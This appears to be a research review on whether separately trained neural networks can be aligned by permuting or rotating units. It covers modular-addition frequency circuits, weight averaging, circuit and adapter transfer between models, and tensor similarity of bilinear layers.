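Reordering the hidden units can't change their frequencies. It changes which position holds each wave, but the wave itself runs over the numbers 0 to p − 1, whose order is fixed. If B has no unit of frequency 14, no ordering of its units will produce one.

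Rotating a transformer's residual stream doesn't help either. The embedding matrix has one row for each number and one column for each residual coordinate, and each column is a sum of waves at the key frequencies. Rotating B's embedding mixes its columns, but the mixed columns still contain only B's frequencies. If A and B share no frequencies, their embeddings have zero overlap under any rotation.

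Relabeling B before matching the units works only if a single multiplier turns all five of B's frequencies into A's. Some multiplier will always turn any one of B's frequencies into any one of A's, but the 3.8 million possible sets of five fall into groups of at most 56 that multipliers can turn into one another. The chance that a random second network falls into the same group as the first is therefore at most about 1 in 68,000.

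Adding a constant s to both inputs and 2s to the output also preserves the task. This doesn't change the frequencies, but it shifts every input phase by ωs and every output phase by 2ωs, so the doubling rule still holds. Two networks with identical frequencies can therefore differ in all their phases.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, prove a general version of this for networks with an embedding table for each input and one hidden ReLU layer. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears once in each row and column, such as the addition table modulo p. Gu and colleagues study minimum-norm solutions, the networks with the smallest total squared weights that give every training pair the right answer by a fixed margin, and treat them as an idealized end point of long training with weight decay.

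Suppose we rename the rows, columns and symbols of a table. Permuting the rows of the embedding tables and the output matrix to match turns each minimum-norm solution for the original table into one for the renamed table. This correspondence is one-to-one, and it preserves the norm and the logits at corresponding entries. The hidden units stay in the same order.

For modular addition, if the training data include every pair, multiplying all the labels by u therefore maps the set of minimum-norm solutions onto itself. The solutions with A's frequencies and those with the doubled frequencies then have the same norm, so weight decay favours neither. If the training data include only some of the pairs, multiplying the labels by u changes which pairs those are, and a particular training set might favour some frequencies.

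### Averaging two units of the same frequency

Now suppose that a matching has found two units with the same frequency and size but a phase gap of δ. Their averaged input weights are

½ cos(ωx + φ) + ½ cos(ωx + φ + δ) = cos(δ/2) cos(ωx + φ + δ/2).

The output phases are 2φ and 2φ + 2δ, so their gap is twice as large, and the averaged output weights are

cos(δ) cos(ωj + 2φ + δ).

The new output phase, 2φ + δ, is still twice the new input phase, φ + δ/2. The averaged unit therefore follows the same rule as the original units, but with smaller input and output waves. With a square activation, its contribution to the logits is multiplied by cos²(δ/2) cos(δ), where the first cosine is squared because the activation squares the input wave.

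| Phase gap δ | Input wave | Output wave | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30° | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| 60° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 120° | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.13 |
| 180° | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

Beyond 90 degrees the contribution is negative, so the averaged unit lowers the score of the right answer.

At 180 degrees, the two units have opposite input weights and identical output weights, because the −1 in the table cancels the shift in phase. Since squaring removes the sign, the units compute the same function, and activation matching would give them a perfect correlation. But averaging their weights produces a unit that is always zero. Flipping the sign of one unit's input weights fixes this and also turns any gap δ above 90 degrees into 180° − δ. A signed permutation can therefore always avoid negative contributions in a network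 with square activations. A relu network doesn't have this symmetry.

A good permutation should exist for wide networks like that of He and colleagues, which has 512 units and only 11 available frequencies. Two such networks will almost always use the same set of frequencies. If each unit's frequency and phase are independent and uniform, the number of units at each frequency will vary a little between networks, but about 92% of the units could still have a partner of the same frequency. Pairing those units in order of phase around the circle would leave a typical phase gap of roughly 20 degrees, which preserves about nine-tenths of their contribution.

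Alignment is harder if a network has separate weights for the two numbers. Each unit then has two input phases, φa and φb. Squaring the sum of its two waves gives a wave in x + y with phase φa + φb, so the unit's output phase must also be φa + φb. Averaging two units preserves this rule too, but the units must be close in both input phases.

Mehendale and Chopra's networks are of this type. Their 128 hidden units use most of the 48 frequencies available for p = 97, which leaves fewer than three units per frequency on average. Mehendale and Chopra found the two phases spread over the whole circle, with the differences between them distributed nearly uniformly, so close partners should be rare even though the networks use largely the same frequencies.

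### Averaging units of different frequencies

A failed matching doesn't have to ruin the averaged network. Consider one position in the hidden layer, and let uA and uB be the two units' values before the activation function, for some question. Let vA and vB be their output weights for some answer. With a square activation, the averaged unit contributes

(½uA + ½uB)² (½vA + ½vB)
= ⅛ [uA² vA + uB² vB + uA² vB + uB² vA + 2uA uB vA + 2uA uB vB].

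The first two terms are the units' contributions in their original networks. The other four are cross terms, and in each of them one of the two units contributes only a single wave. For example, the term uA² vB contains one wave from B's unit. If the phases in the two networks are independent and uniform, that wave averages to zero over the possible phases, and so does the whole term.

A wide layer contains many such positions. The sum of the original contributions grows in proportion to the number of units, while the sum of the cross terms grows only as its square root. In a wide enough network, the logits of the average are therefore approximately

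⅛ (A's logits + B's logits).

Both circuits survive at one eighth of their strength. If each network gives its highest logit to the right answer, the sum of their logits is also highest there, and accuracy stays at 100%.

The loss can still rise a lot. Suppose p = 113 and, in both networks, the correct answer's logit is 12 higher than each of the 112 wrong ones. Each network's loss is about 0.0007. In the averaged network, the gap shrinks to 12/8 + 12/8 = 3, and the loss is ln(1 + 112e⁻³), or about 1.9. Multiplying the averaged network's logits by 4 restores the gap to 12 and removes the barrier. Ito and colleagues had to rescale the outputs of their very wide image classifiers in a similar way.

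Good accuracy after averaging is therefore not evidence that units correspond. The averaged network here can be correct on every input even when the two original networks have no frequencies in common, so that every pair of units has zero overlap in weights and the matching is arbitrary.

The calculation depends on several simplifications. It uses a square as the activation function, and relu, unlike a square, doesn't split a sum of two waves into separate terms. The relu network that He and colleagues trained still worked when relu was replaced with a square, but this doesn't show that an average of two relu networks would work. The calculation also assumes that the phases are independent and well spread, and that the layer is wide enough for the cross terms to cancel. A transformer with a handful of frequencies may well have enough units, but it also has an embedding. Averaging the two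 embeddings as well as the two input matrices would reduce each circuit to 1/32 of its strength and add terms that pass one network's embedding through the other's input weights. The calculation doesn't guarantee that these terms cancel.

### Experiments with trained networks

Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, applied weight matching to grokked networks. They trained 16 one-layer transformers on 40% of the input pairs for p = 113, and all 16 reached 100% test accuracy. For every pair of networks, they searched for permutations of the 128 residual coordinates and the 512 hidden units, then computed the inner product of their full weight vectors, scaled so that identical networks score 1. After matching, the scores ranged from about 0.12 to 0.26. For one pair, they report a score of 0.18 with matching and almost exactly zero without it.

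Opus and Lu call their own alignment invalid. Their code permuted the weight matrices but not the biases, so the reordered network no longer computed the same function. It also didn't account for the symmetries inside attention heads. When they tested the code by scrambling a network and restoring it, they got a perfect score of 1 because the same incomplete function did both steps and the mistakes cancelled out. Comparing the logits of the scrambled network with those of the original would have exposed the error. They didn't measure loss barriers or frequencies, or run ablations.

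Mehendale and Chopra tried rotations instead. When they passed one network's hidden activations to another's output weights, accuracy was 1.0%, the level of guessing. When they first fitted a rotation on the training questions to bring the two networks' activations as close as possible, accuracy on the test questions rose to 95.8%. The same procedure gave at most 1.4% when the activations came from a network that was untrained, trained on random labels or trained on multiplication. They conclude that the networks trained from different seeds all have the same representation in different orientations.

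That conclusion seems too strong, because Mehendale and Chopra also report a centered kernel alignment of only 0.096 between the hidden layers of grokked networks, lower than the 0.142 between untrained ones. Layers that differed only by a rotation would score 1. The layers must have something in common for the rotation to work, but it may be only a small part of what they contain. The answer itself is an obvious candidate for the shared part, since the output weights of any network that solves the task must be able to recover it from the hidden layer.

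Rotating activations doesn't align weights, either. The rotation mixes the units after the nonlinear function, and in general no change to the incoming weights can produce the same mixture. Mehendale and Chopra didn't test permutations, but another of their measurements suggests they would align the networks poorly. They took the 60 strongest directions in each network's input weights and compared the subspaces those directions span. The overlap between seeds was 0.466, slightly below the 0.487 expected from random subspaces. Reordering or rotating the hidden units wouldn't change this overlap, because the directions describe patterns over the input numbers.

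Truong mixed the weights of different networks without aligning them, then continued training. Each experiment began with two transformers that hadn't yet grokked. Truong treated each network's weights as one vector, split it into a length and a direction, and combined the length from one network with the direction from the other. In all 40 combinations, half of them on addition and half on multiplication, the final frequency spectrum was closer to that of the network that supplied the direction. A random direction at the same angle did not have this effect.

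Truong also started training from directions partway between the two networks. As the starting direction moved from A to B, the final circuit's spectrum stayed close to A's and then switched to B's, rather than blending the two. Between 82 and 88% of the change happened within one step that covered a quarter of the way from A to B. For addition, the switch came 24 to 30% of the way along if A's weights were large, and 64 to 89% of the way if they were small.

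This differs from the wide average above, where both circuits remain. The further training could explain the difference, since both circuits might be present in the mixture before one becomes dominant. Truong compared the spectra at the end, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of each circuit was there at the start.

### Connected solutions

Even if no permutation removes the barrier on the straight line between two solutions, another low-loss path may connect them. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, looked for such paths between independently trained two-layer transformers that add modulo 97. Their method changes one part of the network at a time, from the embedding through the attention heads and hidden layers, while keeping the loss low. Along the paths they found, loss on the full table stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy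 above 99.85%. They repeated the experiment ten times with similar results.

Tian and colleagues conjecture that all the low-loss solutions form a single connected region. Ten successful searches support this but can't rule out separate regions that training rarely reaches. According to the paper, the paths also aren't straight, so the result doesn't show whether averaging would work.

A connecting path also doesn't show that the two ends use the same circuit. The logits are a sum over frequencies, so a network with spare units could gradually add B's frequencies while still using A's, and then drop A's. Every network along the path could answer correctly, even if the ends had no frequencies in common. Tian and colleagues didn't measure frequencies along their paths, so we don't know whether this happens. It would fit what Lubana and colleagues found in image classifiers, where curved low-loss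 paths joined networks that relied on different cues.

The paper is mainly about a different relationship, between the weights that fit the training pairs and the weights that fit the held-out pairs. Tian and colleagues argue that grokking happens when these two regions of weight space overlap only partly, so that a network can enter the first region long before it reaches the overlap. Changing only the split can prevent grokking. When they always put a + b and b + a on the same side of a 50% split, validation accuracy stayed low throughout training. This is a reason to measure barriers between aligned networks on the full table, because a line with low training loss might pass through networks that have only memorized the training pairs.

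Gu and colleagues prove that, for addition modulo q and any other family of finite commutative groups, even the worst minimum-norm solution approaches perfect held-out accuracy as the group grows. This holds for any fixed fraction of the group's operation table used for training. For Latin squares chosen uniformly at random, however, no learner that sees only the training entries can reliably reach any fixed accuracy on the rest.

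Their experiments are consistent with this. They renamed the rows, columns and symbols of the addition table modulo 97 in ten random ways, and all 30 networks trained on the renamed tables generalized, with a median held-out accuracy of 100%. All 24 networks trained on unstructured Latin squares fitted their training entries but ended with less than 0.14% accuracy on the held-out entries. The training seed accounted for about 93% of the variation in when the networks trained on renamed tables generalized.

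The theorem therefore implies the same outcome for all these solutions, but it doesn't determine their frequencies or whether the solutions are connected. Gu and colleagues also note that their trained networks may not be exact minimum-norm solutions.

### A direct test

None of these experiments aligns grokked networks with a valid permutation and then measures barriers, frequencies and ablations together. The test would take little compute, since the networks are small.

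Before averaging, the experimenter should check that the reordered network gives the same logits as the original on every question. The matching algorithm can be tested on two controls with known answers. The first is a shuffled copy of A, which should have no barrier with A after matching. The second is a copy of A with its labels doubled and its units shuffled. It has the same loss as A, but if A's key frequencies are those found by Nanda and colleagues, the copy shares none of them. If the algorithm gives this copy a good score, that score can't be measuring shared waves.

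Relabelling can also vary the number of shared frequencies while keeping the networks the same. Suppose A and B each use five frequencies for p = 113. B can be relabelled in 56 ways that give different multipliers for its frequencies. Each of the 25 pairs of one frequency from A and one from B matches under exactly one of these relabellings, so some versions of B will share one or more frequencies with A, and many will share none. If shared frequencies allow networks to align, the barrier after matching should be lower for the versions that share more. All versions of B have the same accuracy, loss and weight sizes, so these could not explain a difference in the barrier.

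For the one-layer networks, the experimenter can also pair units directly by frequency and phase. If this gives a much lower barrier than weight matching, then weight matching missed a good permutation. Otherwise, the networks probably differ by more than the order of their units.

The experimenter should record loss and accuracy separately at points along the line between the networks, with and without rescaling the logits. The frequencies of the averaged network show which circuits it contains, and removing frequencies from the logits, as Nanda and colleagues did, shows which of those circuits work. Suppose A and B share no frequencies and their average is accurate. If the average still answers correctly when only A's frequencies are removed, and also when only B's are, it contains two working circuits. The experimenter should take these measurements before any further training, which might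 remove one of the circuits, as it may have done in Truong's experiments.

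## Whether a circuit can be carried across an alignment

A researcher carries a circuit from network A to network B by using the alignment to match each of its components to one in B. This always works if B is a relabelled copy of A, because only the names of the components have changed. If A and B come from separate training runs, the matching is only a prediction about which components correspond, and the researcher has to check it by intervening in B.

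### Relabelled copies

Sweeney tested relabelled copies by moving adapters between them. An adapter is a small, separately trained change to a model's weights that teaches it one task, here telling positive film reviews from negative ones. After training an adapter, Sweeney copied the original model, then reordered the copy's residual coordinates and flipped some of their signs, which leaves the outputs of these models unchanged. The table shows the accuracy with different versions of the adapter.

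| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with adapter | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Copy without adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |
| Copy, adapter unchanged | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| Copy, adapter reordered but signs ignored | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Copy, adapter reordered and signs flipped | 0.944 | 0.950 |

The difference between 0.945 and 0.944 is a single review.

Suppose m is a column of the adapter's change to a matrix that reads from the residual stream. If the sign of the coordinate it reads has flipped, the correct column for the copy is −m, and using m instead gives a squared error of ‖2m‖², or 4‖m‖². About half the columns have this error, so the expected total is twice the adapter's squared size. Leaving the adapter out would give an error equal to its squared size. By this measure an adapter with the wrong signs is worse than none, although on TinyLlama it still kept about a quarter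 of the gain in accuracy.

Relabelling also changes the coordinate numbers that interpretability findings rely on. Sweeney ranked the residual coordinates of four language models by importance, multiplying each activation by its gradient, and repeated this on relabelled copies. The copies' outputs matched the originals' to within rounding error, but each model's two lists of top ten coordinates had no numbers in common. Mapping the numbers back made all ten match. The same was true of the coordinates most involved in Llama-2's refusals of harmful requests.

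Changing the residual coordinates doesn't affect how the hidden units are numbered. Sweeney cites a study of BERT that traced the link between Ireland and Dublin to unit 2141 in one layer and unit 1122 in another. Reordering BERT's hidden units would change both numbers.

The algebra guarantees that all these transfers succeed. Their success confirms that the conversion rules and the code are correct, but it can't show that two separately trained models have anything in common.

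### Models with a common ancestor

Fine-tuned versions of one model fall between exact copies and separate runs. They no longer compute the same function, but they start with the same coordinates, and fine-tuning mostly leaves these in place. When Sweeney matched Qwen2.5-1.5B to its mathematical version, 96.2% of the coordinates matched the one with the same index. This percentage can also identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B descends from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and all of its coordinates matched those with the same index in that model. The figure was 91.5% for the closest sibling model and 0.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, which comes from a separate pretraining run.

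Even when two models share coordinates, some components transfer poorly between them. An adapter trained on the mathematical version raised the base model's accuracy on film reviews from 0.549 to 0.844, but one trained on the base model raised the mathematical version's accuracy only from 0.630 to 0.654. A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model left 30% of the variance unexplained in that model and 67% in the mathematical version, where a newly trained autoencoder left 33%. Refitting the match between coordinates raised the transferred autoencoder's unexplained share to 82% with a permutation, 94% with a signed permutation and over 100% with a rotation.

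A transfer can fail because the matching is poor, even when a perfect matching exists. Sweeney relabelled copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B in known ways, fine-tuned them for 1,500 steps with different data or seeds, and moved steering vectors between them. These vectors are directions added to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour, for example to make its text more positive. Matching each final model to the original and combining the two matchings recovered only 11% of the coordinates, and the transferred vectors had 18% of the effect of vectors made for the target model. Chaining matchings between checkpoints two steps apart recovered 91% of the coordinates, and the transferred vectors had 80% of the effect.

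### Separate pretraining runs

Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have residual streams of the same width but come from separate pretraining runs. Sweeney fitted several kinds of map from one model's residual stream to the other's on about 70,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, and tested them on the same number of new tokens. The maps were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

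| Map | R² on new text |
|---|---|
| Same coordinate numbers | −0.97 |
| Permutation | −0.74 |
| Signed permutation | −0.72 |
| Rotation | 0.15 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.47 |

Matched coordinates can be correlated even when the score is negative. Each coordinate here has a variance of about 1. If a coordinate and its partner have correlation ρ, using the value of one as the prediction for the other gives an average squared error of 2 − 2ρ, so R² is 2ρ − 1, which is negative whenever ρ is below 0.5. The score of −0.72 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.14, compared with 0.01 for coordinates that only have the same index. The signed permutation therefore pairs coordinates that are somewhat related, but much too weakly to treat the two sets as the same.

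Some coordinates match better than average. For a smaller pair, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Sweeney ran the matching separately on Wikipedia articles, school maths problems and short Python programs, and kept only the coordinates that got the same partner and the same sign all three times. Of 896 coordinates, 28 (3.1%) passed. If the three matchings were unrelated, we would expect about 0.0003 coordinates to pass, so chance doesn't explain the 28, though a quirk common to all three kinds of text could still produce false matches.

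Sweeney then tested whether matched coordinates have similar effects. The experiment adds a fixed amount to a coordinate in a middle layer of one model, adds the corresponding amount to its partner in the other, and correlates the resulting changes in the two models' logits on new text. Ten of the 28 pairs had a negative fitted sign, so pushing the two coordinates in opposite directions should have similar effects. Opposite pushes of eight standard deviations gave an average correlation of 0.185 for these ten pairs, compared with −0.010 for pushes in the same direction and 0.022 for a random coordinate in the second model. All ten pairs had a higher correlation with opposite pushes than with same-direction pushes. Results were similar for the stable negative pairs in two versions of TinyLlama (0.169, from three pairs) and in the larger Qwen models (0.189, from six).

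These correlations are small. At 0.185, the change in one model's logits accounts for only about 3% of the variance in the other's. The size of the push also affects the comparison. At two standard deviations, ignoring the sign changed the correlation from 0.132 to −0.112, nearly the same size but negative, as expected if the effects are roughly linear. At eight standard deviations this symmetry disappears, perhaps because such a large push disrupts a model similarly in either direction.

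A few coordinates in separately trained models have partners with weakly similar effects, but this falls far short of carrying over a circuit. The experiment doesn't show which heads or hidden units read these coordinates, or whether the same ones read them in both models.

### Transferring a pruning mask

Researchers have carried much larger structures across an alignment in pruned image classifiers. Iterative magnitude pruning trains a network, removes the 20% of weights closest to zero, resets the rest to their values from an earlier point in training, and trains again. After 12 rounds, 0.8¹² or about 7% of the weights remain, and the mask records which ones.

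*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* tested whether a pruning mask from one VGG-16 network works in another. The researchers pruned network A, reordered the neurons of a separately trained network B to match A, and applied A's mask to B. They then reset B's remaining weights to earlier values and retrained it. With masks from up to 12 rounds of pruning, B reached the accuracy of the full network. The transferred mask also kept working at higher sparsity than the simpler method of removing B's own smallest weights all at once.

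Without the permutation, A's mask failed at every level of sparsity. The unpermuted mask is a good control because it keeps the same number of weights in each layer, so the permuted mask's success must come from which units it connects. Weight matching had evidently matched units that could play similar roles in the network.

But a pruned subnetwork isn't yet an explained circuit. The mask comes from the whole task of sorting images into ten classes. Even at 7% of a VGG-16, the subnetwork has roughly a million weights, and the experiment doesn't identify what any part of it computes.

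Retraining is a bigger problem because it lets the remaining weights adapt, which would hide whether the original B relied on other connections to do the same job. The experiment therefore shows only that the connections A kept are a good set for B to learn with. Testing a circuit requires leaving B's trained weights unchanged, switching off everything outside the mapped circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives.

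### Rotating one model's features into another

A rotation can map a direction from one network to another even when no single coordinate in the second network matches it. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tried this on two kinds of transformer. The smaller ones had two layers and about 104,000 parameters, few enough to analyse in detail. Their input was a sequence of brackets of three types, and their output was the nesting depth and whether the sequence was still valid. The larger ones were nine versions of the language model Pythia-70m, trained from different seeds.

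McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream of one model and applied it to another. In the bracket models, it did worse at every point inside the network than predicting the average activation would. In Pythia, this was true from the third layer onwards. McCann then fitted a rotation to bring the two models' activations on the same inputs as close together as possible.

After this rotation, the same autoencoder explained 98 to 99% of the variance in bracket models that shared their input and output weights, and about 97 to 99% in fully independent ones. In Pythia it explained 85 to 99%. McCann concludes that models trained from different seeds compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation.

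A control in the same paper weakens this conclusion. McCann gave the bracket models' autoencoders random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and the autoencoders still explained 94 to 98% of the noise's variance. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct inputs that contain none of the model's features, as long as they vary as much as real activations do in each direction. The rotation may restore reconstruction mainly by lining up the directions in which the activations vary most.

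A more informative test is whether each feature switches on for the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's strengths in the two models rose from 0.01–0.08 before the rotation to 0.25–0.44 after it, depending on the layer. Between 15 and 51% of features then had a correlation above 0.5. Noise couldn't produce this agreement, so the rotation carries over some individual features, though many others still respond quite differently.

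The rotations looked random. Their distance from the identity matrix averaged 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give 32.00. Even the closest permutation was 29.6 away, so no reordering of coordinates comes near the fitted map. But a rotation fitted to two unrelated sets of activations would probably look random too, so the randomness is not evidence of how well the models correspond.

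Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models' coordinates differ by a random rotation. An autoencoder has an output direction for each feature, and McCann compared these directions between autoencoders trained on different Pythia seeds, without rotating anything. If the coordinates differed by a random rotation, the directions shouldn't line up until after that rotation. But in the middle layers, the closest match for each feature had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 (1 means the same direction). Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the closest match would have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann suggests that the autoencoders' outputs agree while their inputs don't. Another possible explanation is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many features barely changed during training.

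The abstract says that the rotation also transfers steering vectors, but the experiments tested only unrotated vectors. In bracket models that shared their input and output weights, a vector for nesting depth worked equally well in the other models, and one for validity needed about four times the strength. In Pythia, all three vectors changed the other models' outputs 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original's. McCann calls this inverted transfer, but KL divergence, the measure used, shows only how much the output probabilities changed, not how they changed. The vectors may have disrupted the other models. The obvious next experiment would be to rotate the vectors before moving them.

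For a more direct test of shared circuits, McCann took five bracket models that had the same input and output weights and aligned four of them with the fifth, the reference model, by reordering heads and hidden units and rotating the residual stream. McCann then checked whether the damage from removing a component in the reference model predicted the damage from removing its partner in an aligned model. Over ten components (eight heads and two MLP blocks), the correlation was between 0.52 and 0.69, even though the models' outputs were almost identical.

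With only ten components, a measured correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.9. The components also differed in importance. Removing the head that tracks depth raised the reference model's loss by 23, while removing either of two other heads with weights of similar size made almost no difference. A method that compares weights could easily pair an important head with an unimportant one.

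The models' weights still differed considerably after alignment, so it isn't clear whether the models used different circuits or the alignment was poor. McCann argues that more searching wouldn't help, because a search to match activations as well as weights matched both less closely than the earlier rotation had. But if so, the earlier rotation was also a better solution to the combined problem, and the search failed to find it.

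### Circuits vary within a single model

Before we can say that a circuit failed to transfer, we need to know how much discovered circuits vary within one network. Bayat Makou and colleagues found copying circuits that were interchangeable despite having different connections. They started each search with every connection between components and removed a connection if replacing its signal with one from a corrupted prompt barely changed the output. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, this left about 2,100 of 80,581 connections.

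The search found different circuits for prompts with common and rare words, and also when it was repeated with new prompts from the same frequency range. Moving the cut-off for removing connections up or down one step changed a circuit's size by a factor of two or three, but its performance on other prompts by at most 5.5 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the models have redundant routes, and that small differences in the prompts determine which route the search removes.

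The same tests can detect real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits that the discovery method then found for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

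A common shortcut when testing a circuit is to keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. This raised the apparent accuracy of the copying circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the circuit's own connections. A circuit mapped from another network could easily pass this looser test because of connections outside the circuit.

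Keeping only the parts of a circuit that recur can reduce the variation. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) runs a discovery method on many random subsets of the examples and keeps the components or connections that the method selects almost every time. It proves that, with 99.9% confidence, these choices would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced a limited number of examples. On the task of completing a sentence with the right name, its circuit for GPT-2 small had 13% of the model's connections, while the ordinary method needed 30% for the same accuracy. But a stable circuit isn't necessarily the only one, because if a model has two redundant routes and the method always picks the same one, it will never find the other.

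The image experiments by Anani and colleagues also show how testing a circuit in isolation can mislead. For each class, they switched off everything outside the circuit and measured accuracy on images of that class alone. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%. The circuits may not be better at recognizing objects, though. A subnetwork that labeled every image a crocodile would score 100% on crocodiles, so the test also needs images of other classes.

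### A test for a transferred circuit

These results suggest how to test whether an alignment carries a circuit from A to B:

1. Search for the circuit in A several times with different prompts, and keep the connections that recur.
2. Match B to A without looking at B's circuits. Then replace every component of A's circuit with its partner, so that a connection from u to v becomes a connection from u's partner to v's partner.
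3. Isolate the mapped circuit in B by overwriting all other connections with their values on corrupted prompts. Measure B's performance on prompts that played no part in the search or the matching.
4. Ablate the mapped circuit by overwriting only its connections, and measure how much performance drops.
5. Do the same with B's own circuits, random circuits and circuits from a shuffled matching.

To put the isolation results on a common scale, let S be the full model's score, S0 its score with every connection overwritten, and SC its score with only the circuit intact. The circuit recovers

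(SC − S0) / (S − S0)

of the model's performance.

Circuits found directly in B provide a standard for judging the mapped circuit. The search should be repeated to find several, because the mapped circuit can't reasonably be expected to agree with any one of them better than they agree with each other. Random circuits show how well a subnetwork of the same size would do by chance. They should have as many connections in each layer as the mapped circuit, and components with similar weights and activity, since removing large components does more damage regardless of what they compute.

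A shuffled matching keeps the shape of A's circuit but gives each component a random partner from the right layer in B. Suppose B's own circuits recover 90% of its performance, the mapped circuit recovers 60%, and random circuits recover 5%. If shuffled matchings recover 10%, the original matching captures much of the circuit, but if they recover 55%, it contributes almost nothing beyond choosing the right layers.

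Another useful control would be to map A's circuit for an unrelated task onto B and test it on this one. If it does just as well, the matching may only be picking out components that B needs for every task. Finally, a shuffled copy of A should give the same results as A.

The isolation and ablation results can disagree. If the mapped circuit works in isolation but removing it does little harm, B probably has another route to the same answer. If removing it does harm but it doesn't work alone, it contains something B needs but lacks other necessary parts. The researcher should also run both tests on the original circuit in A, because a circuit that was incomplete in A can't do better in B.

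Two networks can have the same total scores and still differ. For example, a modular addition network A and a copy B with its labels doubled may have no key frequencies in common. Yet if we pair their units by position, removing any group of units from A raises the total loss by exactly as much as removing their partners from B.

Comparing the damage question by question would reveal this, because the effect on x + y in B equals the effect on 2x + 2y in A, which generally differs from the effect on x + y in A.

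## Comparing computations without matching units

Two modular-addition networks can both work by adding angles even when they have no key frequencies in common and their units can't be matched well. A comparison that ignores how units are ordered or mixed might detect what the networks share. But it doesn't show which part of one network corresponds to which part of the other, so it gives no way to transfer a circuit from one to the other.

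Two networks can match in their functions, their algorithms or their units. Suppose network A computes x1x2 by multiplying its two inputs, while network B computes it as ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)². Their functions are equal, but most people would call the algorithms different, and B needs two hidden units where A needs one. The two modular-addition networks arguably share an algorithm, but none of their units correspond, and their functions differ because they give different scores to wrong answers.

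Even a very simple function can be computed with many different hidden activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied linear networks that compute y = W2 W1 x. As with the linear steps inside an attention head, any invertible map can stretch and mix the hidden activations without changing the output. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden activations for a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task perfectly.

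Braun and colleagues prove that the hidden layers of solutions with the smallest total squared weights can differ only by a rotation or reflection, so they all have the same pattern of similarities between inputs. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights, but not to noise in the inputs, also restricts the hidden layer. Weight decay could therefore be one reason separately trained networks often have similar hidden layers.

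Braun and colleagues also show that networks with the same hidden activations can compute different functions, since their output weights may differ. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that similar representations guarantee functional similarity on every task derived from the input. The two results are compatible because the theorem concerns what could be extracted from the hidden layer, whereas the function a particular network computes also depends on its output weights.

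### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare functions using only the weights. Their method, tensor similarity, works for networks built from multiplications instead of functions such as relu. The basic component is a bilinear layer,

y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where L, R and D are weight matrices. Each hidden unit takes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them. Output k is then

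y_k = Σ A_kij x_i x_j, where A_kij = Σ D_kh L_hi R_hj.

The first sum is over pairs of inputs and the second is over hidden units h. The numbers A_kij form the weight tensor. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the tensor, because each entry adds up their contributions.

Since x1x2 = x2x1, the output depends only on the sum of A_k12 and A_k21, so different pairs of entries can give the same output. Symmetrization removes this remaining ambiguity by replacing both entries with their average.

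For the network that multiplies its inputs, L = (1, 0), R = (0, 1) and D = 1, so the only nonzero entry of the tensor is a 1 in position (1, 2). In the network that subtracts squares, the first unit adds ¼ to all four entries. The second adds ¼ to the two off-diagonal entries and subtracts ¼ from the two diagonal ones, which leaves

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | ½ |
| x2 | ½ | 0 |

Symmetrizing the first network's tensor gives exactly the same table. The method therefore shows that the two networks compute the same function, even though no reordering of units could turn one into the other.

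For functions that aren't equal, we need a measure of how close they are. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the average product of the two networks' outputs when every input is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. This sounds as though it requires sampling, but there is an exact formula. For a single bilinear layer with one output and symmetrized tensors S and T, it is

⟨f, g⟩ = 2 Σ S_ij T_ij + trace(S) trace(T).

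If the networks have several outputs, ⟨f, g⟩ is the sum of the results for each output. The similarity score is ⟨f, g⟩ / √(⟨f, f⟩⟨g, g⟩), which lies between −1 and 1.

Let f = x1x2 and g = x1² + x1x2. Then ⟨f, f⟩ = 1, ⟨g, g⟩ = 4 and ⟨f, g⟩ = 1, so the tensor similarity is 1/√4 = 0.5. If x1 and x2 were equal in all the available data, g would be twice f on that data, and the cosine similarity of the outputs would be 1. Tensor similarity would still be 0.5, because it takes all possible inputs into account.

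A score of 1 means that the functions are equal up to a positive factor, because an inner product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths only when the vectors point in the same direction (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). For a single layer, the converse also holds, so functions that differ only by a positive factor always score 1.

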